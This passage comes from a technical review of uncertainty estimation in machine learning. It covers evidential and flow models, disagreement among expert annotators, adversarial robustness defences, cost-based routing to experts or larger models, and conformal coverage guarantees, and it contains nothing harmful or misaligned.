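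*JUCAL* reports a better result for ensembles after calibrating their epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together. As the training data grew, the epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets with the larger ensemble and on five of six with the smaller one, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic fall. This result covers only the half of the test that varies the amount of data. According to the paper, the size of the estimates is also hard to compare across datasets.

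Both sets of results are averages over many test cases, so they can look correct even when individual estimates are wrong. Shuffled labels are an easy test because they add the same amount of noise to every input, whereas real ambiguity varies between inputs and the estimate has to reflect that variation. The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides the percentage increase in the epistemic estimate by the percentage increase in the aleatoric estimate as label noise grows. For the table of 100 labels, this ratio is about 0.01 but the rank correlation is 1, so the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about the same correct estimate.

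None of these experiments runs both halves of the test on an evidential network. The November 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues includes evidential networks, but only on practical tasks. On ImageNet, the network of Sensoy and colleagues and the posterior network did worse than an ordinary classifier at choosing which images to decline. They were also among the worst at detecting photographs of textures, plants and animals unlike the training data. By contrast, Shen and colleagues found good detection on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues had warned of such reversals. On nine of their 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted the ranking on ImageNet.

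Hofman and colleagues also used the epistemic estimate to choose which examples to label next. Total uncertainty did at least as well on photographs and clearly better on tabular data, although epistemic uncertainty should be the best guide because new labels can reduce it. On the tabular data, most methods did not beat choosing examples at random, and the strongest were calibrated classifiers, which estimate only aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers suggest that this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between two classes, where labels are informative. They add that the problem may be with current estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than with the idea of using it to choose examples.

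One of their demonstrations did show the intended separation. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, learned from a stream of examples that suddenly shifted to a new, noisier region. The epistemic estimate jumped and then fell as examples accumulated, while the aleatoric estimate stayed high.

### When a model's own errors look like noise

A model can estimate total uncertainty accurately and still attribute it to the wrong cause. In *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study this problem in conditional flow models, which generate random samples of the outcome for a given input. Each sample starts as random noise and moves along a learned velocity field until it becomes a prediction. Robotics and biology researchers increasingly use these models in place of networks that predict a single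 value. The spread of the samples looks like an estimate of noise in the outcome.

Neural networks learn broad trends before fine detail. Suppose the true outcome has no noise but alternates rapidly between +1 and −1 as the input changes. An ordinary network that has not yet learned the alternation predicts 0 everywhere. A flow model that has not learned it either mixes the outcomes of neighbouring inputs, so half its samples are near +1 and half near −1. Their variance is 1, although the true noise is zero. More training or data would shrink this variance, so the uncertainty is epistemic, but the samples look the same as they would if the outcome were noisy.

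Sharma and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this process, in which the model's output at each input is a weighted mixture of the true outcomes at nearby inputs. The variance at one input is then

learned variance = average noise nearby + variance of the true means nearby

The second term is the detail that the model has not learned. Under further conditions on the weights, they prove that, averaged over inputs,

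learned variance ≥ true noise variance + squared error of the mean prediction

In the alternating example, both sides equal 1. If the model has learned part of the pattern and gives the correct value a weight of 75 per cent, its mean prediction is off by 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25, which is less than the variance of 0.75.

The proof does not cover ordinary neural networks, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained flow models on a curve that combined a slow wave with a fast one. To limit how much detail the models could learn, they stopped training early, penalised rapid changes, or replaced the network with a simpler smoothing method. In all three cases, the average variance fell steadily as the models learned more detail. Across several curves, the excess variance and the squared error had a correlation of 0.85.

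The excess variance is useful if the user needs only total uncertainty. On tasks in robot control and cell biology, intervals built from the samples contained roughly the intended share of outcomes without conformal calibration, until the models began to overfit. The spread of four standard methods, including dropout and an ensemble, also included variation from detail the models had not learned. On the synthetic curve, their intervals were less accurate because they were centred on the smoothed prediction, where few true outcomes lay.

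Deep evidential regression was a baseline on three tasks of predicting a simulated robot's performance. The comparison measured the coverage and width of its intervals, which depend only on its total predictive distribution, so it does not show whether evidential regression also wrongly attributes its errors to noise. There is good reason to expect that it can, because its likelihood does not determine how total uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

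Training several flow models and measuring their disagreement might not solve the problem, because they may all miss the same fast wave and predict the same inflated variance.

This result shows why the data half of the test has to include the aleatoric estimate. Total uncertainty falls with more data, as it should, so a researcher who measured only the total would miss the error, which is that the aleatoric estimate falls too.

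### When experts disagree

Medical images offer a more realistic test of the aleatoric estimate, because several experts can label the same image. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on chest scans with possible lung nodules, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina. Each network marked which pixels it assigned to the nodule, tumour or other structure. The benchmark did not include evidential networks.

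Each estimate was tested on a task that matched its definition. The epistemic estimate was used to detect unfamiliar images, and the aleatoric estimate was compared with the experts' disagreement pixel by pixel. For most combinations, the matching estimate did better than the other one. An ensemble of five ordinary networks was the best choice overall. But for every method that modelled epistemic uncertainty, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, so total uncertainty added little to the aleatoric estimate. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant did not help.

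Entropy computed separately for each pixel, however accurate, cannot show whether experts agree that a nodule exists. This matters for the lung scans, because the four radiologists who marked each image disagreed mostly about whether a nodule was present, not about where its edge lay. Suppose two radiologists mark the same round nodule and the other two mark nothing. Two of the four have marked each pixel in the circle, so an ideal entropy map shows 1 bit at each of those pixels. The map would be identical if all four saw a nodule but two marked only the left half of the circle and two only the right half, because two of the four would again have marked each pixel.

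Christensen and colleagues found that averaging the map into one score per image could make large nodules look unfamiliar and small ones familiar, because larger nodules have more uncertain pixels. Dividing by the length of the nodule's border instead worked better.

A developer can instead train a model on the disagreement, for example to predict what share of radiologists would mark any nodule. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) takes a related approach, fine-tuning a model on labels that combine several experts' answers. The experts are then needed only for the training images, not for each new patient.

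Evidence from facial expressions suggests that training directly on the distribution of annotators' labels is competitive. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.657 with annotators' disagreement about the emotion on a face, and a baseline trained this way reached 0.671. The epistemic estimate reached 0.586, although it should have had little to do with ambiguity. The difference between the two estimates' correlations was statistically clear but small, so a face with a high epistemic score could easily be familiar but ambiguous.

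Disagreement between observers also limits what any uncertainty estimate can achieve. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) examined retinal images in which two observers had marked the blood vessels. The observers disagreed on 5.3 per cent of the pixels, and 91.7 per cent of that disagreement lay within two pixels of a vessel's edge. On the disputed pixels, every method was close to guessing. An uncertainty estimate cannot determine whether the model is wrong there, because that depends on which observer's marking counts as the truth.

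### Small deliberate changes to the input

The tests so far do not use inputs designed to mislead the model. An adversarial input has been deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that alters the network's output. The change can raise the evidence for a wrong answer, so that the system accepts it, or lower the evidence for a right answer, so that the system needlessly rejects it.

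Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, demonstrate the first kind of harm. They gave pictures of clothes to an evidential network trained on handwritten digits. As they made stronger adversarial changes to one picture, the network's total evidence for it rose, and the network increasingly treated it as a familiar digit. The network's training had not changed, so its true epistemic uncertainty about clothes was the same throughout.

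Evidential networks were already known to be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and in 2021 Kopetzki and colleagues proposed a defence that smooths a network's predictions over small changes to the input. Barker and colleagues report that the smoothed network is still markedly overconfident on adversarial inputs.

Their own defence needs no retraining. It makes several altered copies of each input that should keep the same label, runs the network on each, and compares the resulting Dirichlet parameters. It measures conflict in two ways. The first is the standard deviation of each class's parameter across the copies, divided by its mean. If three copies give a class parameters of 40, 40 and 40, this measure is zero. If they give 70, 10 and 40, it is about 61 per cent. The second measure rises when one copy produces strong evidence for two or more classes. The more conflict there is, the more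 the method reduces the total evidence.

In the best cases, this reduced the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepted by about 55 per cent, and the share of adversarial inputs by about 90 per cent. Accuracy on familiar inputs stayed high. The method needs only one trained network, but it has to run each input through that network several times.

The second measure makes the separation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty worse. An output such as (30, 30, 30) should mark a noisy input, but the defence treats it as conflict and removes evidence. Vacuity then rises, and the noise looks like ignorance. This is harmless if the system declines every uncertain case, but not if it handles ambiguous and unfamiliar cases differently.

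Another defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered inputs as well as the originals. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared existing versions and found that several made classifiers more accurate on adversarial inputs but made their uncertainty less useful for identifying wrong answers. Such a classifier makes fewer mistakes, but a check based on its uncertainty can miss more of those that remain.

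Their alternative trains an evidential network to keep all its Dirichlet parameters stable. During training, they search for the small input change that most disturbs the logarithms of these parameters, and penalise the disturbance. Because the penalty applies to both increases and decreases, it discourages false evidence for wrong answers and lost evidence for right ones. They prove that if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, the parameters' total, S, changes by at most a factor of e^ρ. For a three-class output with S = 93 and ρ = 0.1, S stays between 84 and 103, and vacuity stays between 0.029 and 0.036. The proof does not establish how small ρ will be for a trained network.

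On CIFAR-10, the method gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier forms of adversarial training, averaged over ordinary and adversarial images. The ranking used total uncertainty, so the improvement is evidence that the network is better at identifying which images to leave unclassified under attack, but not that its epistemic estimate is correct.

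## When does the kind of uncertainty change the best decision?

The kind of uncertainty changes the best decision when a system can pass a case to someone who knows more, and the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for abstaining. The source of the error then matters because an expert can correct a model's mistakes but cannot remove noise from the outcome. If the system can only answer or abstain, total uncertainty is enough. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that one suitable score per case is enough to build the best abstention rule.

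### The cheapest of three actions

In *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, Peale, Devic and colleagues split the expected loss from a model's answer into two parts. The irreducible loss is what a perfect predictor, which knows the true probability of each outcome, would still incur. The reducible loss is whatever the model incurs on top of that. They assume that routing buys the perfect prediction for a fixed cost r and that abstaining has a fixed cost a, both in the same units as the loss:

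cost of answering = irreducible loss + reducible loss

cost of routing = irreducible loss + r

cost of abstaining = a

The best action is the one with the lowest loss. Irreducible loss adds the same amount to answering and routing, so routing is better than answering when the reducible loss exceeds r. Routing is better than abstaining when the irreducible loss is below a − r, and answering is better than abstaining when the total loss is below a. The table uses r = 0.10 and a = 0.40.

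| Case | Irreducible | Reducible | Answer | Route | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Answer |
| Mostly model error | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 | Route |
| Very noisy, some model error | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Abstain |

The mostly noisy case and the case of mostly model error both have a total loss of 0.35, so a router that uses only total uncertainty has to treat them alike. If they are equally common, answering both gives an average loss of 0.35 and routing both gives 0.275. Answering the noisy case and routing the other lowers the average to 0.25.

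With these values, the system should answer every case whose total loss is below 0.10, because the reducible part cannot exceed r. Between 0.10 and 0.40 the choice is between answering and routing, and above 0.40 it is between routing and abstaining. Both choices depend on the split between reducible and irreducible loss. If the loss from abstaining were less than r, no case would be worth routing and the split would not affect the decision.

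The difference is largest for the two scans from the start of this report. With squared error summed over the two classes, a prediction of 50 per cent has an expected loss of 0.5 for either scan. For the blurred scan, all of this loss is irreducible, so abstaining gives the lowest loss. For the scan of the unknown disease, all of it is reducible because a specialist would recognise the disease with certainty, and routing the scan to the specialist gives a loss of only 0.10.

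The rule works for any proper loss (also called a proper scoring rule). With logarithmic loss, it recovers the entropy formula. If the second-order distribution Q is correct and the model predicts the mean of Q, the expected irreducible loss is the aleatoric term and the expected reducible loss is the epistemic term.

### Several labels per case make the split checkable

The router has to estimate both losses before it consults anyone. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) defines a condition under which estimates from Q are right on average. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases for which it outputs the same Q, the distribution of their true outcome probabilities matches Q. Ordinary calibration requires only that the average of those probabilities match the prediction.

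Suppose a classifier gives 100 scans a 50 per cent probability of disease. Either all 100 are ambiguous, or half are clearly diseased and half clearly healthy. As with the two coin machines described earlier, distinguishing these possibilities requires at least two labels per scan. If two specialists label each scan independently, they will disagree on about half of the scans if all are ambiguous, and on none if all are clear.

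For squared error, a case's irreducible loss equals the chance that two independent labels for it disagree. If the specialists disagree on 10 per cent of the 100 scans, the irreducible loss averages 0.10 and the reducible loss 0.40, so the hospital should route the group. If they disagree on 45 per cent, the irreducible loss averages 0.45 and the reducible loss 0.05, so the hospital should abstain.

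A model can also learn from such pairs directly. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict two experts' answers together, using the first answer to help predict the second. If the first answer changes the model's prediction for the second, the model had not learned the true probabilities. Let p be the probability that the first specialist answers "diseased", and p′ the probability that the second does so if the first has. For a calibrated model, the variance of the true probability within the group is p × (p′ − p), the same formula as for formability. This variance is 0 for the ambiguous scans, where p′ stays at 0.5, and 0.25 for the clear ones, where p′ is 1.

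Label pairs reveal only the average and variance of the true probabilities. This is enough for squared error, but logarithmic loss needs more labels. In a credit-risk task, *ProbabilityBench* (2026) measured an error of only 0.017 in the predicted distribution of label pairs, but 0.144 in the predicted distribution of true probabilities.

Using each case's label frequencies as its true probabilities underestimates the irreducible loss. If a scan is truly 50/50, two labels will agree half of the time by chance, and the scan then looks certain. For squared error, the estimate is on average (k − 1)/k times the true irreducible loss, where k is the number of labels per case. With two labels, a group of blurred scans appears to have an irreducible loss of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The router would then send them to a specialist at an apparent total loss of 0.35, when the right decision is to abstain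 at a loss of 0.40. Dividing the estimate by (k − 1)/k removes the bias.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested how many labels they needed on two image collections with several labels per image, CIFAR-10H (everyday objects) and FER+ (facial expressions). They grouped images by predicted class and confidence, estimated each group's aleatoric uncertainty from half of the labelled images, and checked the estimates on the other half.

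| Labels per image | Error on CIFAR-10H | Error on FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | – |

The average aleatoric uncertainty on FER+ was about 0.6 nats, so the error with one label per image was as large as the average uncertainty. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks had an error of 0.308 on CIFAR-10H, about the same as the error with two labels per image. The smallest errors somewhat understate the true error, because the reference values also came from a limited number of labels per image (about 50 on CIFAR-10H and ten on FER+) and so share the estimates' bias.

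Repeated labels do not exist for every task. For example, a patient's illness has only one outcome. Where they do exist, the labels have to be independent. If two specialists learned the same mistake, their agreement will make an ambiguous scan look clear.

### How calibration limits the router's losses

Peale and colleagues prove that higher-order calibration leads to good routing. Suppose every predicted Q is within a distance ε of the actual distribution of true probabilities in its group, and no loss exceeds B. Then the estimated loss of each action is wrong by at most Bε/2. A router that picks the action with the lowest estimated loss can underestimate that action's loss and overestimate the best action's, so its loss per case is at most Bε higher than that of the best router that sees only the model's prediction.

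The bound holds for every proper loss with that maximum and for every r and a, so a developer can change the costs without retraining. But the bound is useful only if calibration is good. Squared error can reach 2, so an ε of 0.05 allows an extra cost of 0.10, which equals the routing cost in the example.

The router used for comparison is also limited, because it has to treat every case in a group alike. Suppose half the cases in a group have a reducible loss of 0 and the rest have 0.20, with r = 0.10. Answering every case or routing every case adds an average of 0.10 to the irreducible loss. Routing only the cases with a reducible loss of 0.20 would add 0.05. Perfect calibration does not close this gap, so the groups have to separate cases that need different actions.

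### When total uncertainty does as well

Peale and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with one input and two outcomes. The true probability oscillated quickly near the centre of the input range and more slowly towards the edges. They trained a small network on 10,000 examples, calibrated it with 100 labels for each of 5,000 inputs, and tested it on 500,000 more. Routing by estimated reducible loss clearly beat routing by total uncertainty, even though the network's ordinary probabilities were well calibrated.

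On a second synthetic problem, ranking cases by total uncertainty did almost as well as ranking them by reducible uncertainty. The outcome was certain for inputs below −1 or above 1, and in between its probability oscillated rapidly between 0 and 1. A network that cannot fit the oscillation predicts about 0.5 throughout the middle. Its squared error there averages 0.5, half of it irreducible and half reducible. Both parts are close to zero elsewhere, so either ranking routes the middle cases first.

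The results on three real datasets were more like those on the second problem. Each case had several human labels, and the distribution of those labels served as the "expert".

| Dataset | Task | Labels per case | Model being routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Classify photographs | At least 47 | ResNet34, 87% accurate |
| SNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | BERT, 85% accurate |
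| ChaosNLI | The same, on 3,113 relabelled pairs | 100 | RoBERTa-large |

The new router beat routing by total uncertainty when the models were used as trained. After ordinary calibration of the models' probabilities, most methods, including routing by total uncertainty, came close to the best result possible with the chosen groups. Peale and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier advantage came from correcting bad probabilities, not from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Total and irreducible loss were highly correlated across the groups, much as Mucsányi and colleagues had found for aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

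The grouping may be partly responsible. For each predicted class, the researchers divided cases into ten groups by confidence. The blurred scan and the scan of the unknown disease have the same predicted probabilities, so this scheme would group them together and assign them the same action. Peale and colleagues suggest adding features such as image blurriness. On a third synthetic problem, ten groups based on the input allowed better routing than 30 based on the model's predictions.

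A simpler method, a regression model trained to predict the reducible loss, sometimes beat the new router when the loss was fixed in advance. It did worse when the researchers changed the loss without retraining the model. They also tested all three actions (answering, routing and abstaining) on SNLI, with r = 0.05 and a between 0.1 and 0.8. A system that could choose among all three had a lower loss than one limited to answering and one of the other two. They did not test a three-way router based on total uncertainty, so the result supports having three actions more than it supports separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

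*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes a scheme that assigns a different action to each combination of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty: trust the answer, collect more data, send the case for review, or abstain. If the two estimates are strongly correlated, nearly every case ends up under "trust" or "abstain".

A better uncertainty signal may not justify the extra computation it requires. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared ways to route questions from a small language model, which answered 49.5 per cent of 8,398 questions correctly, to a larger one, which answered 67.5 per cent correctly. One method repeated each question with the answer options in a different order and checked whether the answers disagreed. It worked best when every method routed the same share of questions, but the second pass used computation that could have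 gone to routing more of them. With equal computation, using the entropy of the first answer allowed 51 per cent of questions to go to the larger model instead of 20 per cent, and accuracy was 61.3 per cent instead of 56.7. Evidential networks do not need a second pass, since they produce their uncertainty estimates with the prediction.

### What the router has to assume

Besides repeated labels, the method needs calibration cases drawn from the distribution that the system will meet in use. This is a serious restriction for rare cases. If a disease appears in one of every 10,000 scans, a calibration set of 5,000 scans has a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it. In that case, the router will estimate the benefit of consulting a specialist from other scans that got the same prediction.

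The rule's other main assumption is that the expert always knows the true probabilities, but a real specialist gives one opinion, which may be wrong. Peale and colleagues extend their proof to experts whose expected loss depends only on the true probabilities, such as a person whose answer is a random draw from those probabilities, like one more label. With squared error, treating that answer as certain doubles the irreducible loss, so ambiguity makes routing less attractive. Averaging k independent answers reduces the multiple to 1 + 1/k. When the uncertainty is mostly model error, routing to one person is still better, because its total is 2 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20, compared with 0.35 for answering.

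### When the expert fails on the same cases

An expert may also lack the knowledge that the model lacks. The total expected loss from routing is then the expert's expected loss plus r. In the case of mostly model error, answering has an expected loss of 0.35, so routing is better only if the expert's expected loss is below 0.25. If the specialist has never seen the disease either, routing no longer helps, even though the model's epistemic uncertainty is as high as before.

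Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the corresponding rule for a system that can pass a case to a second model. It should pass the case when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for using it. The first model's confidence is therefore enough to decide when the second model is equally reliable on every case, but it fails when the second model is a specialist. In one experiment, the second model was trained on all the dog photographs in ImageNet but only a few per cent of the others, and routing by low confidence sent it non-dog photographs that it was bad at classifying.

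Confidence was also a poor guide to routing when labels were very noisy. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Both models were then close to guessing on those classes, but the first model's low confidence still meant that their images went to the second. A small network trained to predict the difference between the two models learned to leave those images with the first, and accuracy was higher at most routing rates. Training this network required held-out examples with answers from both models, but did not require separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

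Different language models often make the same mistakes. In one set of test results, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so a stronger model may repeat a weaker one's mistake more convincingly.

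A conformal prediction set can help choose between experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that picks the expert who is best at telling apart the labels in the set. If the set contains two skin conditions, a doctor who rarely confuses those two is a better choice than one who is more accurate overall but often mixes them up. The method needed up to 91.3 per cent fewer labels from each expert than trained alternatives, and it kept its accuracy when labels were scarce.

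Published systems respond in opposite ways to the same kind of uncertainty because experts differ in what they can resolve. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) switches to a larger model only when epistemic uncertainty is high and aleatoric uncertainty is low. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* sends ambiguous faces to people and rejects unfamiliar inputs. That makes sense if people can judge a mixed expression and many unfamiliar inputs match none of the available emotions. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), an AI agent asks the user a question when the request is ambiguous and checks the facts when the request is clear but information is missing.

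These mappings are compatible with the cost rule if each action has its own estimate of the loss that would remain after it. For example, asking the user can resolve ambiguity in a request that routing it to a larger model cannot. Whether the loss is reducible therefore depends on the action, so labeling the uncertainty "epistemic" or "aleatoric" is not enough to determine the right one.

### A fixed budget needs a ranking, a fixed price needs magnitudes

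Suppose specialists have time to review 20 per cent of a hospital's scans. They should review the 20 per cent with the highest reducible loss, provided each is worth reviewing. The estimates of reducible loss only have to rank the scans correctly. Their scale doesn't matter, because doubling every estimate or taking its logarithm would select the same scans.

If the hospital instead pays r for each referral and can make as many as it likes, it should refer a scan when the reducible loss exceeds r, so the estimates must be accurate around r. Halving every estimate would preserve the ranking, but the hospital would no longer refer scans whose reducible loss is between r and 2r. Using a threshold to decide when to abstain likewise requires accurate estimates of irreducible or total loss.

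Evidential networks can sometimes provide the ranking, because they often give unfamiliar inputs less evidence than familiar ones. This helps if experts are most useful on unfamiliar inputs. Among familiar inputs, even the ranking is doubtful, because the ideal total evidence is the same for all of them. Even if evidence worked as a true count of observations, it would not always be a good guide. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested the number of past observations as a confidence score for film recommendations. When tastes had changed over time, raising the threshold failed to improve accuracy as often with this score as with random abstention.

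Magnitudes are a bigger problem because, in belief matching, the regularisation weight λ sets the reducible share of the error on familiar two-class inputs. For a Dirichlet output, the reducible squared error is the variance of Q, which equals the total squared error divided by S + 1. The target that Shen and colleagues derived implies that belief matching aims for S = 2 + 1/λ on these inputs. The table shows an input whose true label probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent, with a routing cost of 0.02 and an abstention cost of 0.40.

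| λ | Ideal parameters | Reducible loss | Answer | Route | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (9, 3) | 0.029 | 0.375 | 0.366 | Route |
| 0.01 | (81, 21) | 0.003 | 0.327 | 0.344 | Answer |
| 0.0001 | (8001, 2001) | 0.00003 | 0.320 | 0.340 | Answer |

Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the case across the threshold, even though the input, the noise and the training data stay the same. With the earlier routing cost of 0.10 and λ at 0.1 or below, an ideally trained network would never route a familiar two-class case, because the reducible loss could not exceed 0.04.

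A network that correctly reports no evidence can also lead to the wrong action. A flat Dirichlet over two classes has a total squared error of 0.5, of which two thirds counts as irreducible. With r = 0.10 and a = 0.40, the estimated loss is 0.50 for answering, 0.43 for routing and 0.40 for abstaining, so the system abstains. For the scan of the unknown disease, the actual loss from routing would have been 0.10. The estimate is too high because the flat Dirichlet treats every probability of disease as equally likely, whereas a specialist would be certain.

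A developer could group cases by the network's probabilities and vacuity, collect several labels for each case in a sample from each group, and measure both losses from those labels instead of relying on the network's own magnitudes. The evidential output would then only have to put cases that need different actions into different groups. Ahdritz and colleagues note that their calibration test applies to any model that outputs a second-order distribution, but neither they nor Peale and colleagues tried it on an evidential network.

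## Does the coverage guarantee survive routing, changed data and attack?

The coverage guarantee does not survive routing, changed data or attack unless the developer corrects for them. It requires exchangeability between the calibration cases and the cases the model answers. Routing removes some cases by a rule, changed data brings in cases that the calibration set did not represent, and an attacker alters inputs. Routing is the easiest to correct for, because the developer knows the rule and can apply it to the calibration cases too. Correcting for changed data or an attack requires knowledge of the new inputs that the developer may not have.

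### Coverage on the cases the model answers

Suppose a system has 90 per cent marginal coverage, answers 80 per cent of its cases and routes the rest elsewhere. Both rows of the table are compatible with the guarantee.

| Routing rule | Coverage on answered cases | Coverage on cases passed on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the hard cases | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Keeps the hard cases | 87.5% | 100% | 90% |

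In general, the miss rate among answered cases can be as high as δ divided by the share answered. If δ is 10 per cent and the system answers only 20 per cent of its cases, up to half of the prediction sets for those cases could miss the truth.

Even a reasonable routing rule can keep hard cases. A common rule is to answer when the prediction set contains one label, but a classifier that confidently mistakes an unknown disease for health also produces a one-label set. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which more than 30 per cent of the sets that contained only "active" missed the true outcome, although the target error rate was 1 per cent. If the marginal guarantee held, those sets made up no more than about one case in 30, so their errors had little effect on average coverage.

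The remedy is to set the routing rule using separate data, then compute the conformal threshold only from calibration cases that the rule accepts. If all cases are independent draws from one distribution, the accepted calibration cases and an accepted new case are independent draws from that distribution restricted to accepted cases. They are therefore exchangeable, so the 90 per cent guarantee applies to accepted cases.

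Calibrating only on accepted cases reduces the amount of calibration data. If the rule accepts 20 per cent of cases, 1,000 labelled cases leave about 200 for calibration. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets then rises from 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Getting it back to 0.9 would take about 5,000 labelled cases, in addition to the data used to set the rule.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) needs no separate data. If a developer sets the acceptance threshold on the calibration cases, a new case differs from them because it had no influence on the threshold. The paper's exact method recomputes the threshold for every new case with that case included, so swapping it with a calibration case does not change the threshold. A faster version computes the thresholds once and adds a safety margin, and its guarantee holds with high probability over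 the choice of calibration set.

The two versions performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and on retinal photographs. With a 10 per cent error limit and 70 per cent of CIFAR-10 images accepted, the faster version erred on about 9.6 per cent of the accepted images. Errors stayed within the limit with all four confidence scores tested as the acceptance rule, but the sizes of the prediction sets differed. A developer could also use vacuity as the acceptance rule. If it ranked images poorly, the sets would be larger but the guarantee would still hold.

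Some selection rules depend on a whole batch of new cases, for example when a hospital lets the model answer the 100 scans with the most evidence each day. Jin and Ren's method handles these rules by swapping each calibration case with the selected new case and checking whether the rule would then select the calibration case. The calibration cases that pass this check are exchangeable with the selected case, and the method sets the threshold using only those cases. For the hospital's rule, they are the calibration scans with more evidence than the day's cut-off.

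The method also works when the rule selects cases by their initial prediction sets, such as cases whose set contains one label. However, recalibration may then add a second label to a case selected for having only one.

### Guarantees for groups and for losses

Coverage on answered cases is an average, so it can hide a group for which the model does badly. Group-wise calibration guarantees coverage within each group named in advance, but every group needs enough accepted cases. Moayedikia recommends about 100 for a stable threshold. If a group makes up 1 per cent of all cases and the router accepts 20 per cent of that group's cases, getting 100 accepted cases takes about 50,000 labelled cases overall.

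The groups can also be the true classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) applies this to checking whether portraits meet the rules for identity documents, where violations are rare. Coverage of the violation class followed the chosen target. Ordinary abstention rules tuned on the same data had equal or lower false positive rates at similar abstention rates, but their coverage of violations did not follow a target.

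Conformal risk control extends the guarantee from misses to other losses. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must not increase as the prediction set grows. For graded eye disease, for example, a set that is wrong by three grades can have a higher loss than one that is wrong by a single grade. With m accepted calibration cases, the developer chooses the smallest sets that satisfy

total loss on the calibration cases ≤ (m + 1)δ − 1

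The expected loss on a new accepted case is then at most δ. Subtracting 1 allows for the largest possible loss on that case. With 199 accepted cases and δ = 0.1, the total loss can be at most 19.

Xu and colleagues' published rule for the exact method rounds (m + 1)δ up, which can allow one miss too many. With ten accepted cases and a 10 per cent limit, the expected miss rate could reach 18 per cent. With 1,000 accepted cases, it could exceed the limit by less than 0.1 percentage points.

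### Threshold-aware conformal routing

*Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) bases the routing rule on the conformal interval itself. It considers engineering decisions that depend on whether a quantity, such as the drag on a car, exceeds a fixed limit. A fast neural network predicts the quantity. If the prediction's whole interval lies on one side of the limit, the system uses the prediction. Otherwise, it runs a slow simulation that gives the correct value.

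If the limit is 10, a prediction of 9.8 ± 0.3 requires a simulation because its interval includes the limit, while a prediction of 6 ± 3 does not. Narrow intervals are therefore most valuable near the limit. The method gives each input its own interval width and trains the network to make the intervals narrow, with extra weight on predictions close to the limit. It then applies ordinary split conformal calibration.

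The guarantee comes from a short argument. If the interval contains the true value and lies entirely on one side of the limit, the decision must be correct. A wrong decision can therefore escape simulation only when the interval misses the true value, which happens in at most a share δ of all cases:

P(the system uses the prediction and the decision is wrong) ≤ δ

Threshold-aware routing limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the system passes on. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the system answers 200 of 1,000 cases. Calibration on accepted cases would allow 20 wrong answers on average among those 200, whereas threshold-aware routing would allow 100. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among answered cases is more useful, since a user can see whether the system answered.

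In practice, error rates were far below the limit. The highest across six datasets was on simulations of airflow around car-like shapes, where the system left 25.7 per cent of cases unanswered. Wrong answers made up 2.38 per cent of all cases, or about 3.2 per cent of those answered.

The method needed 14 to 75 per cent fewer simulations than standard conformal intervals. The largest reduction was on a circuit congestion task, where the share of cases needing simulation fell from 46.4 to 11.6 per cent. Much of this reduction came from more accurate predictions, since an equally accurate version without the extra weight near the limit needed simulations for 15.3 per cent of cases.

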